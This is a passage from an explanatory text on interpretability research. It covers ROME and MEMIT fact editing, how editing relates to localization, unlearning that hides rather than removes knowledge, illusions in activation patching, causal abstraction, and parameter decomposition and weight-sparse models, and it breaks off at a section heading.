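ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests this account by writing new facts into a single MLP. The activations of the MLP's neurons at the subject's last token form a vector $k$, the key. The MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, turns the key into a value $v = Wk$, which is added to the residual stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) ROME changes $W$ so that one key produces a new value.

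The key $k_*$ is the average of the subject's keys after 50 short random texts, which makes it less dependent on what comes before the name. To find the new value $v_*$, gradient descent searches for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same. Only then does ROME change the weights:

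$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the new value and the old one. The matrix $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which directions keys commonly take. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that $\hat Wk_*$ is exactly $v_*$. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and it moves every key's value along the same line. For any key $k$, the change is

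$$(\hat W - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for everything else.

### An edit in two dimensions

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an MLP has two neurons and writes two numbers, the first for "Seattle" and the second for "Paris". Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

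The Space Needle's key is $(1, 0)$, and its current value is $(1, 0)$, which represents "Seattle". Another Seattle landmark has the key $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the same value.

If we ignore $C$ by setting it to the identity matrix, then $\Lambda = (-1,\ 1)$ and the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This edit changes the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, but the other landmark's value becomes $(0.4,\ 0.6)$, which also favours Paris. That landmark's key overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its value gets 60% of the change.

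Now suppose that the two neurons tend to be active together, so that $C$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ points along $(2,\ -1)$, and the result is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Original value | Edited, ignoring $C$ | Edited, using $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Other landmark, (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.2) |
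| Rare key, (0.6, −0.8) | (0.2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.8, 1) |

With $C$, the other landmark stays in Seattle, though its value still moves by 20% of the change. But the last row shows that the value for a key pointing in a rare direction now changes as much as the value for the Space Needle's own key. ROME doesn't eliminate the damage, but shifts it to keys that seldom occur in ordinary text.

### How well the edits worked

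Meng and colleagues built a dataset of false facts, CounterFact, and scored each edit in three ways. Success means that the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score checks that similar subjects, such as other things in Seattle, still favour the old answer. On 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately, the scores were:

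| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed many facts about similar subjects, and restricted fine-tuning often failed when the prompt was paraphrased. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with "a fellow physician", and the edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new facts than text from restricted fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

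### Thousands of facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which stores a whole batch with one update per layer:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the desired values minus the current ones. $C_0$ is a multiple of the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, and the multiple sets how strongly the update protects old memories. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new memories together, so it doesn't force any key to produce its new value exactly, as ROME does.

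MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J). It first finds the change that each fact requires in the residual stream at layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on, recomputing the activations after each edit.

The researchers then used MEMIT to write 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases correctly, while its accuracy on unrelated facts fell slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they made the same edits one by one with ROME, the model answered only 21.0% of the edited prompts correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

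### The best layer to edit

If ROME works because it edits where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates that fact. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts and found that both tracing effects and edit quality peaked in the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made the comparison fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some as late as layers 16 to 20.

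The edits still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how far an edit raised the new answer's probability, and adding each fact's tracing result increased this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing may have had little left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in scores on average, which left tracing much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with an artificial task that copied the noisy input of causal tracing, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better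 than using the trace to choose one.

Both findings can hold because layers add their outputs to a shared stream. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together add 5 units of "Seattle" for the Space Needle. Restoring their outputs in a noisy run brings "Seattle" back, so tracing correctly identifies them. An edit at layer 6 that adds 8 units of "Paris" still changes the answer without changing those layers' weights. An edit can therefore override the information from a layer other than the ones that carry it in a normal run.

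Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but it means that ROME's edits no longer support the claim about where facts are stored. The hypothesis itself still needs explaining, because randomly reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Causal tracing also remains useful for other choices, such as which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens.

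### Consequences that don't follow

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and a list of Seattle's landmarks would have to leave it out. Researchers call these changes ripple effects. The success, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores don't measure them, so an edit can score well on all three while the model still gives contradictory answers.

Meng and colleagues reported one such failure themselves. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit. This happens because ROME attaches the new value to the key that the model computes at the end of "Space Needle". A prompt that begins with Seattle produces different keys, for which the fraction in the update formula is close to zero, so the MLP's output hardly changes.

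Questions about the country use the edited key, but the search for $v_*$ doesn't require the model to answer them correctly. It optimises one relation and tries to preserve what kind of thing the subject is. The model will answer "France" only if later layers derive the country from the city. If they read the country from the original representation of the landmark, the edited model can place the Space Needle in Paris and in the United States. Meng and colleagues also warn that a successfully edited model still generates plausible but made-up details. After the edit to Curie's field, the model generated text crediting him with the first vaccine.

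### Damage from repeated edits

Each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, and these changes accumulate. If every edit moved an unrelated value by 1% of its length in a random direction, 100 edits would typically move it by 10% of its length, and 10,000 edits by its whole length. ROME computes $C$ once from ordinary text, so it does not specifically protect facts inserted by earlier edits.

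*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits from CounterFact to GPT-J one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, neighbourhood scores fell steadily and the model lost earlier edits, until it failed abruptly. ROME inserted every new fact until that point. MEMIT sometimes failed to insert one, as we might expect from a method that compromises between old and new memories, but it lost only about a third as many earlier edits. MEMIT's good result on 10,000 facts therefore applies to a single batch, and updating a model repeatedly is harder.

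Anyone who has the weights may also be able to detect an edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identified the edited layer from the rank-one form of ROME's update, and the relation that had changed from the edited matrix.

### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Unlearning means trying to remove some knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge about cyberattacks, without harming the rest. Developers usually check it by asking the model questions about the topic. A low score may mean the knowledge is gone, or only that the model no longer expresses it.

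Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly released unlearned models with those of the original model, using the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. The result shows that a low test score is poor evidence of removal, though it covers only one subject area and is weak evidence about methods outside the sample.

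Superposition may be one reason training hides knowledge instead of deleting it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network whose features share directions. Deleting the direction of an unwanted feature B also removes part of a wanted feature A that overlaps with it, while suppressing B's output can leave A's intact. For example, if B's output passes through a ReLU, a very negative bias on that output turns it off for every input. The hidden vector still contains B, so reversing the bias change restores B's output.

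### Knowledge editing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the original argument to choose which weights to edit. In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues justify editing particular neurons and MLP matrices by findings that these weights densely encode facts, citing both the ROME and MEMIT papers. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, the better justification is that editing those weights works.

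Some newer methods try to remove a whole concept instead of replacing one answer. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced PISCES, which decomposes MLP weight vectors into interpretable features and removes those that belong to the concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PISCES reduced accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7%. It erased concepts only modestly better than earlier methods but preserved other knowledge much better, by up to 31%. Results depend heavily on the choice of features. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) reports that removing standard SAE features damaged the knowledge meant to be kept almost as much as the knowledge meant to be erased. Training the features to separate text about the two kinds of knowledge made them more selective.

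*TULIP* (2026) also chooses where to intervene. It uses the logit lens to find the layer where an answer has finished forming, which varies by input, and intervenes only there. It reports gains across several benchmarks and model families. Hase and colleagues had found that knowing where a fact was located hardly helped with erasing it, but they located facts by causal tracing, which measures something different from the logit lens, and scored edits by the model's answers.

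Others doubt that removing knowledge after training can be made reliable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods, and argues that models aren't organised in a way that suits precise removal. The alternative is to control what a model learns, or where it stores it, during training. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a training method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules, which developers can switch off. Anthropic has not tried it on its largest models, and warns that some of this knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

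## What a successful edit proves

Hase and colleagues found with ROME that an edit can work exactly as predicted without showing what the model does when nobody edits it. Steering raises the same problem. When Templeton and colleagues strongly activated Claude 3 Sonnet's addition latent, the model treated a function that multiplies as if it added. This result does not by itself show that Sonnet uses the latent to work out what code does, because that conclusion combines five claims that each need their own test.

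| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Read the activation on new texts, without editing | The reading misses cases where the concept appears |
| The model can use it | Add the feature where it is absent | The output doesn't change as predicted |
| The model does use it here | Replace the feature's value with its value from a matched prompt | The answer stays the same, even when other components can't compensate |
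| Nothing else does the job | Remove the feature completely | Part of the behaviour survives |
| The label is right | Edit cases where rival labels predict different outputs | A rival label predicts the outputs better |

The addition edit is good evidence that Sonnet can use the latent, and some evidence that its label is right. But the function in the prompt multiplied, so the researchers supplied an addition signal that the prompt didn't call for. To learn whether Sonnet relies on the latent when a function does add, we would have to remove it while Sonnet processes such a function. A high AxBench score has the same limitation, because it measures how a model responds to a feature that someone has inserted.

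If Sonnet gives the same answer after a component is removed, the test doesn't show whether Sonnet had been using that component. It may have been using another route all along, or other components may have taken over after the edit (self-repair).

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even the claim that a model can use a feature is doubtful when the researcher found the feature's direction by searching for one that produces the desired output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which copying the activation from one run into another changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the copied activation can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

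Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. With an input of 1 the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$, and with an input of 5 they are $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first gives:

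| Patched direction | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by $4/\sqrt 2$ along the patched direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$, which does not affect the output, but the patch also moves $h_2$ away from zero, and this changes the output. The result looks as good as patching $h_3$, even though the patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

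Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that encodes which name came first. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, the reductions were 140.7% and 127.5%, so that result hardly depended on dimensions the model doesn't use.

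"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows that patching one direction can work by activating a dormant pathway, and that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. ROME makes rank-one edits, so it may sometimes work the same way. That would explain why its success is such weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects the right answer. In the toy network, the direction of $h_3$ splits into two perpendicular parts:

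$$(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8) + (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$$

The first part doesn't affect the output, because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction appears to be an illusion even though it carries the signal.

The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5. Wu and colleagues expect the gap to grow if we rescale the remaining part to length 1, as the original code does. But in this network, rescaling makes both directions give exactly 5. The test fails to separate them with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that GPT-2 is different because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

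The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The MLP patch made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log odds without changing the answer. But GPT-2 normally prefers the right name by a wide margin, so reducing that margin by 46.7% is substantial, especially since several components share the job of choosing the name.

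A better argument for an illusion is that patching the entire MLP had almost no effect, and slightly favoured the right name (−8%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for every learned direction. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If one direction in the MLP accounts for 46.7%, the rest must account for about −55%. The patch therefore changed one of two contributions that normally cancel. That direction may still be interesting, but the MLP as a whole doesn't provide the model with information about which name came first.

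Learned directions often have more effect than the whole activation. On a set of movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS on the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across 14 models. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence. Their comparison can't detect every illusion, because the misleading direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as patching all three units.

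### Activations the model never produces

A patch can also create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Suppose all of a layer's normal activations lie within distance 1 of the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is at distance 1.41. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens for almost any shape of the normal region, given enough patches. It also measures shifts away from normal activations for difference-in-means edits, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

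The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. Whether the shift is harmless can depend on the claim being tested. If the final output is unchanged, a claim about the output may be safe while a claim about an intermediate layer is wrong. Strong edits are an obvious concern, and some published experiments multiply features by as much as 15.

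Rejecting edits that move an activation too far from its normal range can miss edits that succeed through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the nearest normal activation was worse than guessing at identifying those edits, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

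Liu and Chen got better results by looking further downstream. They reran each edit while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same output. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, so passing the test does not prove that an edit works through a normal mechanism.

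In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where DAS had to change the verb without using the directions that normally carry the signal. The risk seems to come mainly from searching hard for an edit outside those directions, although the test can't detect pathways that stay in range.

### Causal abstraction

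Causal abstraction is a formal standard for judging whether a network implements an algorithm. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm have the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

Take an algorithm that receives four items and checks whether $(a = b)$ has the same truth value as $(c = d)$. For the base input $(1, 1, 2, 3)$, the left comparison is true and the right one false, so the output is "false". For the source input $(4, 5, 6, 6)$, the left comparison is false. If we copy only that value into the base run, both comparisons are false and the algorithm outputs "true". A network that implements this algorithm should also switch to "true" when we copy the part of its activation that represents the left comparison:

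$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The alignment map $\phi$ rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and the matrix $D$ selects the coordinates that represent the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps of these coordinates that give the algorithm's answer. If $\phi$ leaves the activation unchanged, each variable has to correspond to a group of neurons. DAS normally uses a rotation for $\phi$, so a variable can correspond to a set of directions.

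If $\phi$ can be any map, the standard can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches the two. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the variable's value itself and select an activation that produces the required answer, so the map does the computation we hoped to find in the network.

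This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to get 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task from Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training data, so the maps had partly memorised names. Testing on new cases is therefore a useful safeguard. Restricting $\phi$ to rotations also helps, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own improvement during training. But nobody has shown that models store everything linearly, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model they were meant to explain.

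### Several explanations that pass

Many explanations can fit the same network even without nonlinear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of about 536 ways to assign logic gates to the neurons of each circuit.

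The researchers also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their variables. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. The causal tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

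The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model's neurons are shared among far more tasks, so we can't extrapolate from XOR to language models. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

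How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations predict the same result for every edit we care about, either is good enough for controlling the model. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different quantities. But to support the claim that "the model computes A or B first", we need an edit for which the rival explanation predicts a different result. The same problem arises in practice when a transcoder reproduces an output by skipping a step.

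### Five dimensions of evidence

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability methods and findings. It has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts where intervening has a meaningful effect |
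| Stability | Do results survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Similarity of latents across seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in predicting the model's behaviour |

Let $M$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as a logit difference, and $S$ the components that supposedly produce it. Then

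$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S\text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

Specificity is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. As an invented example, suppose $M$ is normally 4, falls to 1 when $S$ is ablated, and is 2.4 when only $S$ is intact. Necessity is then $(4 - 1)/4 = 0.75$ and sufficiency is $2.4/4 = 0.6$. If ablating $S$ also changes two control behaviours by 1 and 2, specificity is $3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5$.

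These scores are informative only when compared with a baseline, so Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the test with random sets of components of the same size. The choice of controls also matters, because an addition latent will look much more specific when the controls are about poetry than when they are about subtraction. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success have little theoretical basis and that testing all five dimensions can take too many resources to be practical. None of these measures checks whether an edit kept later activations in their normal range, or whether a rival explanation would score equally well, so both need separate tests.

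### Testing the addition latent

The claim about Sonnet's addition latent is too imprecise to test. A more precise version is that when Sonnet predicts what a short function returns, later layers use this latent to determine that the function adds.

A suitable test would use pairs of functions that differ only in whether they compute `a + b` or `a * b`. With inputs 2 and 3, the right answers are 5 and 6, and the measure is the logit of 5 minus the logit of 6. The researcher first copies the whole residual stream at the latent's layer, at every position, from the multiplication run into the addition run. This should reproduce the multiplication run's output exactly, and the resulting change in the measure is the reference. The researcher then copies only the latent's value, keeps the SAE's error term, and repeats the edit in the opposite direction. These edits never raise the latent above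 a value that Sonnet produced on a matched prompt.

If the claim is right, lowering the latent in the addition run should reduce the preference for 5, and raising it in the multiplication run should increase that preference. Suppose the whole-stream patch changes the measure by 8 and the latent alone changes it by 3. If the latent still has this effect when later neurons stay within their normal ranges, Sonnet probably uses it here. The remaining change of 5 would mean that other features matter too, so the claim that "nothing else does the job" would be false.

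Testing the label requires different functions. The latent already responds to a function that adds only by calling another function, which counts against the label "plus sign". In Python, `+` also joins pieces of text, so `"2" + "3"` gives `"23"`. If removing the latent disrupts this answer as much as it disrupts the numeric answer `5`, "combining two things" describes the latent better than "addition".

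The claim that Sonnet uses the latent to recognise addition in these functions would be refuted if swapping the latent had no more effect than swapping random latents of similar strength. The researcher would need to test this over many pairs of functions and numbers, and also with later components frozen so that they couldn't compensate. Even if the claim were false, strongly activating the latent could still make Sonnet treat multiplication as addition.

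## Choosing how complete an explanation to aim for

Testing the addition latent properly would take many pairs of functions and several controls, and would settle a claim about only one latent out of millions. Nobody can explain a whole production model at that rate. Some researchers still want a complete account but now decompose the weights instead of the activations. Others train new models that are easier to interpret. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now mostly try to understand only as much of a model as a particular safety problem requires.

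### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders imitate parts of a model with functions that the model doesn't contain, so it is hard to say what their latents correspond to in the weights. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the attribution-based version, treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and writes it as a sum:

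$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

Each component $P_c$ should contain one mechanism, so that the network needs only a few components on any given input.

The earlier pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, shows what a good decomposition looks like. Each column of its matrix $W$ is one feature's direction, so we can split $W$ into five pieces with one column each. When only feature 1 is present, the other four pieces receive no input and affect only the other four outputs, which are zero anyway. In the version with a bias of −0.447, a neighbouring output gets 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 with its piece and −0.447 without it, and the ReLU turns both into zero. We can therefore delete or weaken the four pieces in any combination without changing the result. The five pieces describe the whole network without including the interference weights in $W^\top W$.

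In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that parameter decomposition can recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that use superposition. In one case, it identified the induction heads of a transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

The main difficulty is deciding which components an input needs. The attribution-based method estimates this from gradients, which can be as misleading here as in attribution patching. A component the size of the whole model also takes a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

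$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as the pentagon requires. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training pushes these values down. To check a prediction of $g$, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. The subcomponent can therefore shrink by any amount when $g$ is 0, but stays unchanged when $g$ is 1.

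Checking random deletions can miss the most damaging combinations. Suppose a logit is 4, and subcomponent A adds 3 to it while subcomponent B subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the logit at 4, so both look unnecessary, but deleting only A reduces it to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversarial search that uses gradients to find the permitted deletions that do the most damage. They also penalised subcomponents that were important on many inputs, because some performed two unrelated functions.

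They applied this method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 working subcomponents, with an average of 205 important at each token. Many of the attention subcomponents span several heads, so analysing one head at a time would miss them. For example, a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" works with a key subcomponent to detect "it" before the verb. As a proof of concept, they also edited by hand the part of the model that helps predict emotions.

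The decomposition is far from complete. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the subcomponents it was 2.72, but with only those of non-zero importance it was 2.94, which the original had reached after 11.8% of its training. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 did about as well by this measure, but it replaced only one layer, whereas VPD decomposed every attention and MLP matrix. The results held up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search but collapsed at 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but they haven't established how much is enough. VPD also beat transcoders at combining sparsity with a low loss, but not when both were trained with matching objectives.

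### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

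The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that had the same loss on ordinary code.

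The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single non-zero weight. One neuron in the first MLP activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels connect to the rest of the model through only 41 edges, so someone might be able to find this circuit without choosing a task first.

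Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 50 give 0.04, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the value of detailed explanations, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit.

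Sparsity makes the models worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues could improve both readability and performance by making the model larger without increasing the number of non-zero weights, but they have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, which discusses the same work, says that weight sparsity guarantees that there are no interference weights but has "a terrible cost" in training. If ordinary neurons are already readable, as Cammarata argues, there is also less to gain from weight sparsity.

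Gao and colleagues have a preliminary method for studying an existing dense model. They train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations in both directions at every attention and MLP layer. They also train combinations of sparse and dense layers to reproduce the dense model's output. As with transcoders, though, the sparse model could produce the same output through different computations.

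Even a circuit extracted directly from a sparse model can be wrong. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces most of the original result, then tests the pruning method on a nonsense task: outputting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, even though the model had never been trained to do this. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

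In another test, the prompts mentioned two people of opposite genders, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. A circuit could succeed by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits apparently did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on those prompts. The post attributes the failures to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. These tests used zero ablation, and the post's author suspects that mean ablation, which the original work used, would have given larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused nodes, because the effects of important nodes can cancel out when all the unused nodes are deleted at once.

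Another approach is to examine single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

### A model for testing the methods

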